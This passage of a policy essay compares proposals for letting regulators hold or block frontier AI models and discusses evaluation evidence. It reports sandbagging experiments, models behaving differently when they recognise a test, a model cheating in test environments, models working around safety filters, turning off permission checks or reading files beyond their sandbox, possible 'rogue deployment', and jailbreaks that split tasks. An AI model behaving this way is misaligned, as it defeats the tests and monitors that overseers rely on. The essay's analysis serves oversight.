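In California, too, alarm over publicly known incidents prompted Newsom's order. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53 but accept that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Reporting has therefore worked best at release, when developers were already publishing most of the information, and worst for internal testing, where officials depend most on reports.

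### Turning a report into a hold

In the EU, the model report already contains most of what a regulator would need to decide whether to allow a release. To require consent, the EU would first have to make developers submit the full report some weeks before release, without the 15-day extension. The Act would then have to forbid release until the AI Office agreed. The Code could not impose this ban alone, because it is voluntary.

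The AI Office would also need a standard for acceptable risk. Each developer now writes its own criteria and decides whether it has met them. The AI Office could approve those criteria before the developer knows how its model will score, and later check the results against them. That would be quicker than writing one standard for every model, and would make it harder for a developer to loosen its criteria just before a launch.

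With 36 evaluators, a hold on every release and every significant update would soon produce a queue. A more realistic rule would let most models go ahead after a short period for objections and require consent only when a model reaches a new level of dangerous ability. The AI Office would need to be able to challenge a developer's rating of its model, because otherwise the developer could avoid the hold by rating the model too low.

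California would have to change more. Its summary of risks from internal use covers the previous three months, so a hold would require developers to file a new document before the use begins. The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries but, as an emergency management agency, might struggle to judge them. The state could instead forbid a developer to proceed without a certificate from one of the independent organisations under SB 813. These organisations would then do much of a regulator's work, and the state would have to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient one.

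## Who could block a model: company proposals and bills in Congress

The European and American reporting laws leave the decision to release a model with its developer. During 2026, companies and members of Congress proposed giving the government a larger role in that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June. By early December, members of Congress had also written three bills, one still a draft, that would let officials block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and have it run a system of evaluations.

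A power to "block" a model can mean that the developer must wait for an official's approval, or that it may release the model unless an official intervenes. In one proposal, the official would have to win a court case before blocking the model.

### A forerunner that only tested

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would have given the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, and imposed fines of at least $1 million a day on developers that did not comply. Testing would have been compulsory before a model reached the market.

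The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* set no pass mark for the tests, which were meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later decisions about regulation. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, explains in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the department would have had 360 days to recommend a permanent system. It could have proposed licensing, a new agency or nationalisation.

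The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter lists no action on it since. The later proposals mostly keep its compulsory tests but move them to the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests models. They differ on what should happen after a bad result.

### OpenAI: wait for the test, then decide

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would turn CAISI's voluntary tests into a legal requirement before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI would only recommend ways to reduce the risks. Its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted by longform.social. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

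So the developer would have to wait for a test but not for a favourable result. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that the federal government should do this job mainly because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. That is a good reason for CAISI to do the testing, but it does not explain why CAISI should be unable to act on what it finds.

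A better argument for the limit is that an official who cannot refuse a release has little power to demand unrelated concessions, as the Commerce Department may have done while Fable 5 was offline. CAISI's warning could also matter later, because a developer that ignored it and then caused a disaster would have to explain the decision in court.

That depends on the developer being liable for the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) regards liability as the part of OpenAI's plan that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that the plan states it only as a single principle. The institute also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, because that industry would have to be built from scratch. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

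### Anthropic: from an aviation model to a court case

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) centrally proposes giving the government legal power to block a deployment or reverse one that has already happened. Anthropic states in the framework that it is more confident about some parts of its plan than others. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that qualified third parties would have to test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

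The blocking power Anthropic proposes for governments would cover only models above a set level of capability and companies above a set size, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI*. The government could use it against a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

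Amodei compared the plan to aircraft certification by the FAA, but a power to block is weaker than certification. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, whereas under a power to block, a developer can release a model unless the agency acts.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

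Even then, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

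Critics also worried about the evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the laboratories as long as it did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products in June because of a letter, without a formal hearing. A court petition need not be slow, since federal judges can act within a day in an emergency. But unlike aircraft certification, this process would require the department to prepare a detailed technical case before it could petition the court, and a judge with no expertise in AI would have to weigh that case against the developer's own experts. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language overriding state laws was imprecise and that the company would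 revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### The FRONTIER Act: a power to stop, with an expiry date

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the original FRONTIER Act to 23 July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

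The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require consent before each release. As in California, a developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time it deployed it. Developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would examine internal use as well as releases, and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

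A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary, but not the verifier, could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. This would let the secretary halt a training run or an internal test, which no official can do under the laws in force in California and New York.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic later used the same figures. The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement and make a full finding later.

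| Step | Time limit | What happens if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | 45 days at most | The order lapses and the developer may resume. |
| Developer's request for a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order | The secretary may issue a final order without a hearing. |
| Secretary's decision after the hearing | 30 days after the request | The secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order still lapses by day 45. |
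| Final order | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | The order lapses. |
| Developer's request to lift an order | 14 days for the secretary to answer | The order stays in force. |

Developers would have protections that Anthropic did not have in June. Each order would have to include the criteria for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would have to describe the fix. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate.

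The bill would also have allowed a narrower response to Fable 5, because an order could apply to particular users or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard was missing.

Amazon's jailbreak probably would not have met the bill's standard, because the secretary would have had to connect a few software flaws to an imminent disaster. The bill excludes information that is already public, but only if it comes from a source other than an AI foundation model. Anthropic's main defence, that other AI models could do the same work, would therefore not have fitted neatly within the exclusion.

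The 18-day Fable 5 shutdown would probably still have ended before Anthropic could bring an ordinary court challenge, because courts could not normally review a provisional order until the secretary had replaced it with a final one. The company would have had to rely on a hearing run by the department that had issued the order.

Another clause would make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would apply only if catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the government's reason, so it might not prevent a repeat of the June export order. Lutnick had cited foreign military-intelligence users, and a future secretary could do the same and argue that the clause did not apply.

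The bill would have worked better for the incidents inside OpenAI and Anthropic, because a developer would have to report "loss of control" of a model even if the model had harmed nobody. The developer would have 72 hours to report it after having good reason to believe it had happened. Officials could have learned of the break-in at Hugging Face before the public did, although they might have struggled to show that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion.

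Trahan has since published a revised version. It keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The original would have overridden many state laws on frontier AI, but the revision leaves stronger ones in place. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

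### MONITOR and SAFE: approval and government testers

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest match to a nuclear consent for external release. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, which the White House insists is voluntary.

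If a refusal were made under a statute, the developer could challenge it in court, which is one clear improvement on the handling of GPT-5.6. The bill would do little about internal use, though, if the duty to get approval began only at release.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

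Government evaluators would work inside the companies, like the NRC's resident inspectors, and would test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Of the three bills, only this one would have the government do the testing itself.

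However, Hashim and colleagues describe the secretary's ordinary power as covering release. If it covers only release, an evaluator who found a problem with an internal model would need an emergency order, or the developer's cooperation, to keep the model away from company systems. The sponsors could close this gap by requiring consent for the riskier kinds of internal access.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or limit the inputs to their development, which could include computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would apply to a whole programme of work, so a company could have consent for each model and still exceed the limit.

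The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only 18 months after it was signed. By comparison, less than four months passed in 2026 between Anthropic's first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5.

The original FRONTIER Act was not obviously faster. The department would have had 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have had a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. That also comes to about 18 months, even if the department had issued that licence the day it finished the rules. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, whichever bill creates it. Congress could shorten the gap by making CAISI's existing tests compulsory straight away and adding the rest later.

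### Where the bills stand

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

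The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Schiff introduced MONITOR a month before that deadline, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The current bills are best read as opening positions for 2027.

The proposals put the main decision in quite different hands.

| Design | Which step it covers | Who tests | Who decides | By what standard |
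|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Release | Energy Department | Congress, later and for all models | None for a single model |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Public release | CAISI, with private assessors elsewhere in the plan | The developer | CAISI only recommends changes |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Deployment, before or after it happens | Qualified third parties | A government agency | Significant risk of catastrophic harm |
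| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Release or use | Evaluators who register with the government | A federal court | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER, July 2026 | Development, deployment or internal use, in an emergency | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, with similar figures |
| MONITOR, December 2026 | Release | Private verifiers | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval for each advanced model |
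| SAFE draft, December 2026 | Tests before internal use and release; power to block release | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary | Government safety standards |

The revised FRONTIER Act would keep roughly the same testers as the July version. In most of these designs, the people who test a model cannot block it. This separation has some value because testers can report problems without having to defend a decision worth billions of dollars. It also means that an official can receive a clear test result and not act on it.

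### What happens when time runs out

A regulator may fail to decide because it is short of staff, because the evidence is poor, or because nobody wants to take responsibility. If the review period expires without a decision, whether the model is allowed or blocked by default determines who bears the consequences.

| Design | Clock | If officials do nothing | How a developer could object |
|---|---|---|---|
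| OpenAI's plan | A deadline for CAISI's evaluation | The developer may release the model. | It can ignore the recommendations. |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | The model stays available. | It can argue its case in court before any order. |
| FRONTIER, July version | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for each final order | The restriction ends. | It can ask for a hearing, and go to court once an order is final. |
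| MONITOR | Depends on the approval procedure | The developer waits, unless the law treats silence as approval. | It can challenge a refusal. |
| SAFE draft | Depends on the testing and blocking procedures | Depends on whether release needs a positive decision. | The sponsors promise due process. |

OpenAI's default protects developers if the agency cannot keep up. But as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out, it also makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Congress could weaken the law without amending it by cutting CAISI's budget. If several companies submitted models in the same month, some might be released untested.

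Much would also depend on when the clock started. If it started when a company handed over its model, the company could submit incomplete documentation and let the time run down while CAISI asked for the rest. CAISI could instead start the clock once it had confirmed that the submission was complete. That check would also need a short deadline, or CAISI could delay a release indefinitely by never accepting the submission.

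If a developer must wait until the agency decides, an official who disliked the company could stall its model without writing down a reason. American courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but they often give agencies a lot of leeway, and the developer might lose its lead over competitors before it won the case.

An emergency order restricts a model that is already in use or under development, so the developer can carry on if the order lapses. The FRONTIER Act would make the government keep justifying its restriction. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, and the provisional order would lapse unless the secretary issued a final order within seven days of a hearing decision. These rules are useful protection against a vindictive official, but they also mean that a dangerous model could return because a department missed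 a deadline.

Whether a release should go ahead when officials miss a deadline depends on whether anyone can undo it. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, officials can let the release go ahead and still stop it later, provided they have a separate power to withdraw it. OpenAI's plan lets the release go ahead but doesn't give CAISI that power. The release of an open-weight model can't be undone. A law could reasonably make developers of the most dangerous open-weight models wait for a decision and let most other releases go ahead when the deadline passes.

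A statute could also require a regulator that needed more time to say so in writing, give reasons and set a new date. The company could then challenge the extension, and Congress could see whether the regulator was understaffed or just slow.

### Prior restraint

In the United States, requiring developers to get official permission before releasing a model raises a free-speech objection that nuclear regulators never face. Courts treat a requirement to get such permission before publishing something as a prior restraint, and they are more suspicious of it than of almost any other limit on speech. A developer that releases a model's weights is publishing a computer file, and people use models to write and to get information.

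The best precedent for developers is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was a form of expression and that requiring its author to get a licence before exporting it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code.

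If a court applied those decisions to AI models, the default on expiry would become a constitutional question. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that such a censor must either give permission or go to court within a short fixed period, and must bear the burden of proof. Unlike ONR, a regulator bound by this rule could not leave an applicant waiting. Anthropic's October draft closely matches this procedure, because the government would have to go to court and persuade a judge.

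Model weights may have a weaker claim to being speech than source code, because programmers write source code for one another to read, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A rule about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is likewise aimed at what the model can do.

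The *Freedman* rules also apply mainly to officials who judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that does not depend on content needs clear standards and effective court review, but not all the *Freedman* protections. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

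The speech objection is weak against a hold on training or internal use, because such a hold stops nobody from publishing anything. It is much stronger against a hold on open-weight releases, or any rule about which opinions or facts a model may express. A law that covered only tested, dangerous functions of hosted models would probably survive a court challenge, though no court has decided such a case. A fixed deadline and quick access to a judge would improve its chances, which is another reason not to copy the nuclear default exactly.

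### Delegated power

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law, but it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A critic could also argue that "unacceptably dangerous" gives the commerce secretary almost no guidance about which products to allow.

The Supreme Court rarely strikes down laws for giving agencies too much discretion, and last did so in 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it let the Environmental Protection Agency set whatever air quality standards were "requisite to protect the public health", a phrase no more exact than those in the AI bills. It rejected a similar challenge in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies. The FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are specific by comparison. SAFE's power to limit how fast capabilities grow would be more vulnerable to such a challenge, because it could control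 the direction of a whole industry. The sponsors could strengthen it by stating the limits' purpose in the law.

A related rule, applied by the Supreme Court in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. The rule is a problem for officials who stretch old laws, as critics said the Commerce Department did with the Fable 5 export order. A new statute that clearly authorized officials to block models would largely resolve this problem.

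Using private testers raises a separate legal problem, because Congress cannot give private companies regulatory power, least of all over their competitors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifiers only report, and the secretary decides. MONITOR would need the same division of roles, with the regulator free to reject a verifier's conclusion. In the 2025 telephone case, the Court accepted a private body's role partly because the government agency still made the final decisions.

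Emergency orders must also satisfy due process. The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous. In a 1908 case, it allowed Chicago's inspectors to seize rotten poultry from a cold store without a hearing, and the owner could sue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern but postpones ordinary court review for up to 45 days, a long time when a model can lose its market lead within weeks. The bill still lets courts hear claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could use that exception to argue, before a final order, that officials had used a valid power against it for political reasons.

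## What evidence could release each stage

Most of the bills and company plans specify who would decide about a model but not what the developer would have to show. A regulator should ask for different evidence at each stage because a different hazard begins at each. No regulator has adopted the pass conditions in this table, but most of the tests and inspections they rely on already exist.

| Stage | Hazard that begins | What the developer can show beforehand | What would count as a pass | Who could check | What stays unknown |
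|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scale-up | Weights worth stealing come into existence. | Security, forecasts and a plan for stopping the run | A professional attack team fails to reach the weight store, and a rehearsed halt works. | Government security inspectors | Which dangerous abilities the model will have |
| Internal use | The model can act on the company's code, data and later models. | Tests of the model, its containment and its monitoring | The model's abilities stay within what the internal controls can handle, and monitors catch planted breaches. | Resident inspectors and outside evaluators | How the model behaves when it does not suspect a test |
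| External release | Strangers can misuse the model. | Attacks on the safeguards, and the record of internal use | Skilled attackers with a stated amount of time get little help beyond what existing tools offer. | Government testers and hired attackers | What far more attackers will find with more time |
| Expanded access | More people, or the same people under looser limits, reach abilities held back before. | The record of earlier use, and tests of the exact new settings | Incidents stay below an agreed rate, and the developer can cut off a user quickly. | Auditors who sample the logs | How the new users differ from the old ones |

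### Finding out what a model can do

A capability evaluation measures a model together with the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. If testers use these badly, the model scores below its real ability, which researchers call under-elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, METR found much larger differences between ways of running a model than between successive versions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A low score is therefore only a weak reason to give consent, although a high score is a good reason to refuse it.

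A model might also score low because it conceals its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the question contained a password. The other three performed as well as they could but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team, which did not know which models were which, had 160 hours of staff time to study the models' answers and internal workings. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

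The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in the sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

For a consent, the model's real ability matters more than whether the model was hiding it. The experiment therefore supports a rule that evaluators briefly train a copy of the model on the test tasks and report the higher score, which would require more access than an ordinary customer has. The experiment was small, and its sandbagging models underperformed because they had been trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might resist this kind of training, although its written reasoning might also reveal the sandbagging.

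Anthropic ran a much lighter check on Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026 alongside Fable 5.1. The model's system card reports that an automated grader examined 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and found no sandbagging that would have affected the results. Reading transcripts was one of the methods that failed in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, though those models were built to defeat it.

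Tests also become too easy. In a test on flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, so the same test could hardly measure any improvement in the next model. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

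Developers then fall back on judgement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to assess automated research for its February 2026 risk report. Outside experts can disagree widely. Two of the chemists who tried Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero on the same scale.

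A pass mark fixed in advance would make such judgements easier to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached the higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what score would have reached it. Even a clear numerical threshold may be hard to apply when measurements are uncertain. In September, Anthropic was looking for a sustained doubling of its pace of AI research as one sign that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a regulator could not tell whether the pace had doubled.

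### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in the two, and passing the test then proves little. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell. The study collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few questions about where each transcript came from. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would have picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. These figures probably overstate how often a model would notice a test without being asked, although a model could also have hidden what it knew.

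Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large change in one newer model. In an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

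Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, also suggests that awareness of a test affects what a model does. In 43% of transcripts, internal signals linked this awareness to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed. The direction of the change matters because a model that behaves better under test can pass when it should fail. A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found cases in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 apparently took its surroundings to be fake and did something unauthorised.

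Researchers therefore need to say exactly what they measured. Drawing on eight experiments with 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness the benchmark covers.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Under a hold, the developer would have to wait until somebody found a better test.

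Evaluators can make a better test by building it from real work. During the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, staff replayed a week of real requests to Anthropic's coding agents, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary of the system card. Evaluators can also adjust the model's internal signals. When Hua and colleagues did this to a model trained to act differently under test, it behaved as it did with real users. Both methods need access that developers rarely give outsiders, which strengthens the case for resident inspectors.

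### Attacks on the safeguards

Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Anthropic reports that the testers never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they succeeded by breaking the task into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the most dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. A regulator should ask the company to test this, to show whether Fable 5.1 gave the testers anything new.

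Because these testers were looking for failures, their 74 hours without finding one are much stronger evidence than 74 hours of ordinary use. But attackers can put in far more effort after release. Britain's AISI often broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, though it had inside information that real attackers would lack. The record of a pass should therefore include how long the testers had and how much they could see.

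A safeguard that passes every test also has to be running. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testers who attacked the public version would not have discovered this, but an inspector could have found it by listing every route to the model and checking the filter's logs for each.

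### Security of the weights

Before training, professional attackers can test security by trying to reach the place where the weights will be stored, and inspectors can check who has access. The absence of any known theft is much weaker evidence of security, because a thief can copy the weights without removing the original.

The model itself may also escape its controls. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model's review included an exercise in extracting its weights. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Controls that contained one model may not contain a more capable one, so inspectors should check them again before internal use, even if the developer passed the hold on training.

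### What outside reviewers can establish

A good reviewer can find errors that the developer missed, but usually works with what the developer provides. METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, with access to the model's written reasoning. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also said it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds.

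METR got broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the companies' most capable internal models and concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. A regulator with power over internal use could have responded by requiring stronger controls.

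When a regulator decides whether to grant consent, it should see the reviewer's criticism along with the developer's case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) offers a precedent. It argued that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage, and was published with an internal review and one by METR. A regulator could require the same kinds of documents before deciding and ask the developer to answer each unresolved objection.

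### What a record without incidents proves

Developers often want to widen access because nothing serious has gone wrong so far. A little probability theory shows how much this proves.

Suppose that every use of a model has the same small chance *p* of causing a serious incident, and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

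(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100,000 uses without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000.

If the next stage has *k* times as many uses as the preview's *n*, the expected number of incidents at a rate of 3/*n* is *kn* × 3/*n*, or 3*k*. For example, if a preview of 100,000 uses had no serious incidents, an expected total of about 30 in the next million uses would still be consistent with that result. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the preview cannot establish that.

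The bound depends only on how much larger the next stage is than the preview. A preview of ten million uses without an incident still leaves room for up to 30 incidents in a next stage of 100 million. To bring the bound down to one, the record would need three times as many uses as the next stage. Growing in smaller steps helps because the developer can stop after the first incident instead of after many.

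In practice, the record is even weaker evidence. Preview partners are mostly trying to do useful work, so their uses reveal little about what attackers will do. Attackers also keep trying until something works, then repeat it or share it, so incidents cluster and are not independent. If the developer changes the model, earlier uses no longer count unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the risk. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every incident, but at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

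Near misses can be more informative than serious accidents because there are enough of them to count. In internal use, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million. A regulator could track that rate from one version to the next long before a serious accident.

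### An invented model at four holds

Suppose a developer plans a model called Alder, which will need four times as much effective compute as the developer's last model. A government team tries to break into the data centre's systems and reaches one employee's laptop, but not the storage for the model's weights. The developer specifies which test results will stop the training run and rehearses a halt on a smaller model. The regulator accepts this evidence, without requiring proof that Alder will be safe, and consents to a fixed amount of training with tests at agreed points.

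Once Alder is trained, a few supervised staff may ask it questions, but the company needs consent before letting it change company code. The company built its internal controls for models that solve up to 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and Alder solves 30%. Outside evaluators then train a copy of Alder on a few correct solutions, and the copy solves 62%. An inspector also plants 20 attempts to reach forbidden files, and the monitoring system misses four.

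The regulator refuses consent. It requires stronger isolation for the code systems and a new test of the monitor. Even if the monitor caught all of another 20 planted attempts, its true miss rate could still be about 14%, so the regulator asks for 300 varied attempts with no misses, which would lower that upper bound to about 1%. The staff keep coding with the previous model while the developer makes the changes. Alder then passes, and the consent lists the systems it may access.

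For external release, the developer proposes a preview with 30 organisations. Hired attackers find a way past one filter, but an older public model completes the same tasks just as well. The regulator accepts this comparison because the evaluators ran it themselves. It consents to the preview with those organisations and that version of the filters, provided the developer can turn off Alder's cybersecurity functions separately.

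The preview produces 200,000 uses without a serious incident, and the developer asks to open Alder to everyone. It expects two million uses in the first month, and the preview record is compatible with about 30 serious incidents in that many uses. The regulator therefore gives more weight to a new round of attacks on the final safeguards than to that record. It consents to general access in steps and checks incidents and near misses before each increase.

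Later, the developer wants to lift the cybersecurity filters for verified security firms. The regulator tests the identity checks and the developer's ability to cut off a firm that misuses the model, because the earlier attacks on those filters are now irrelevant.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

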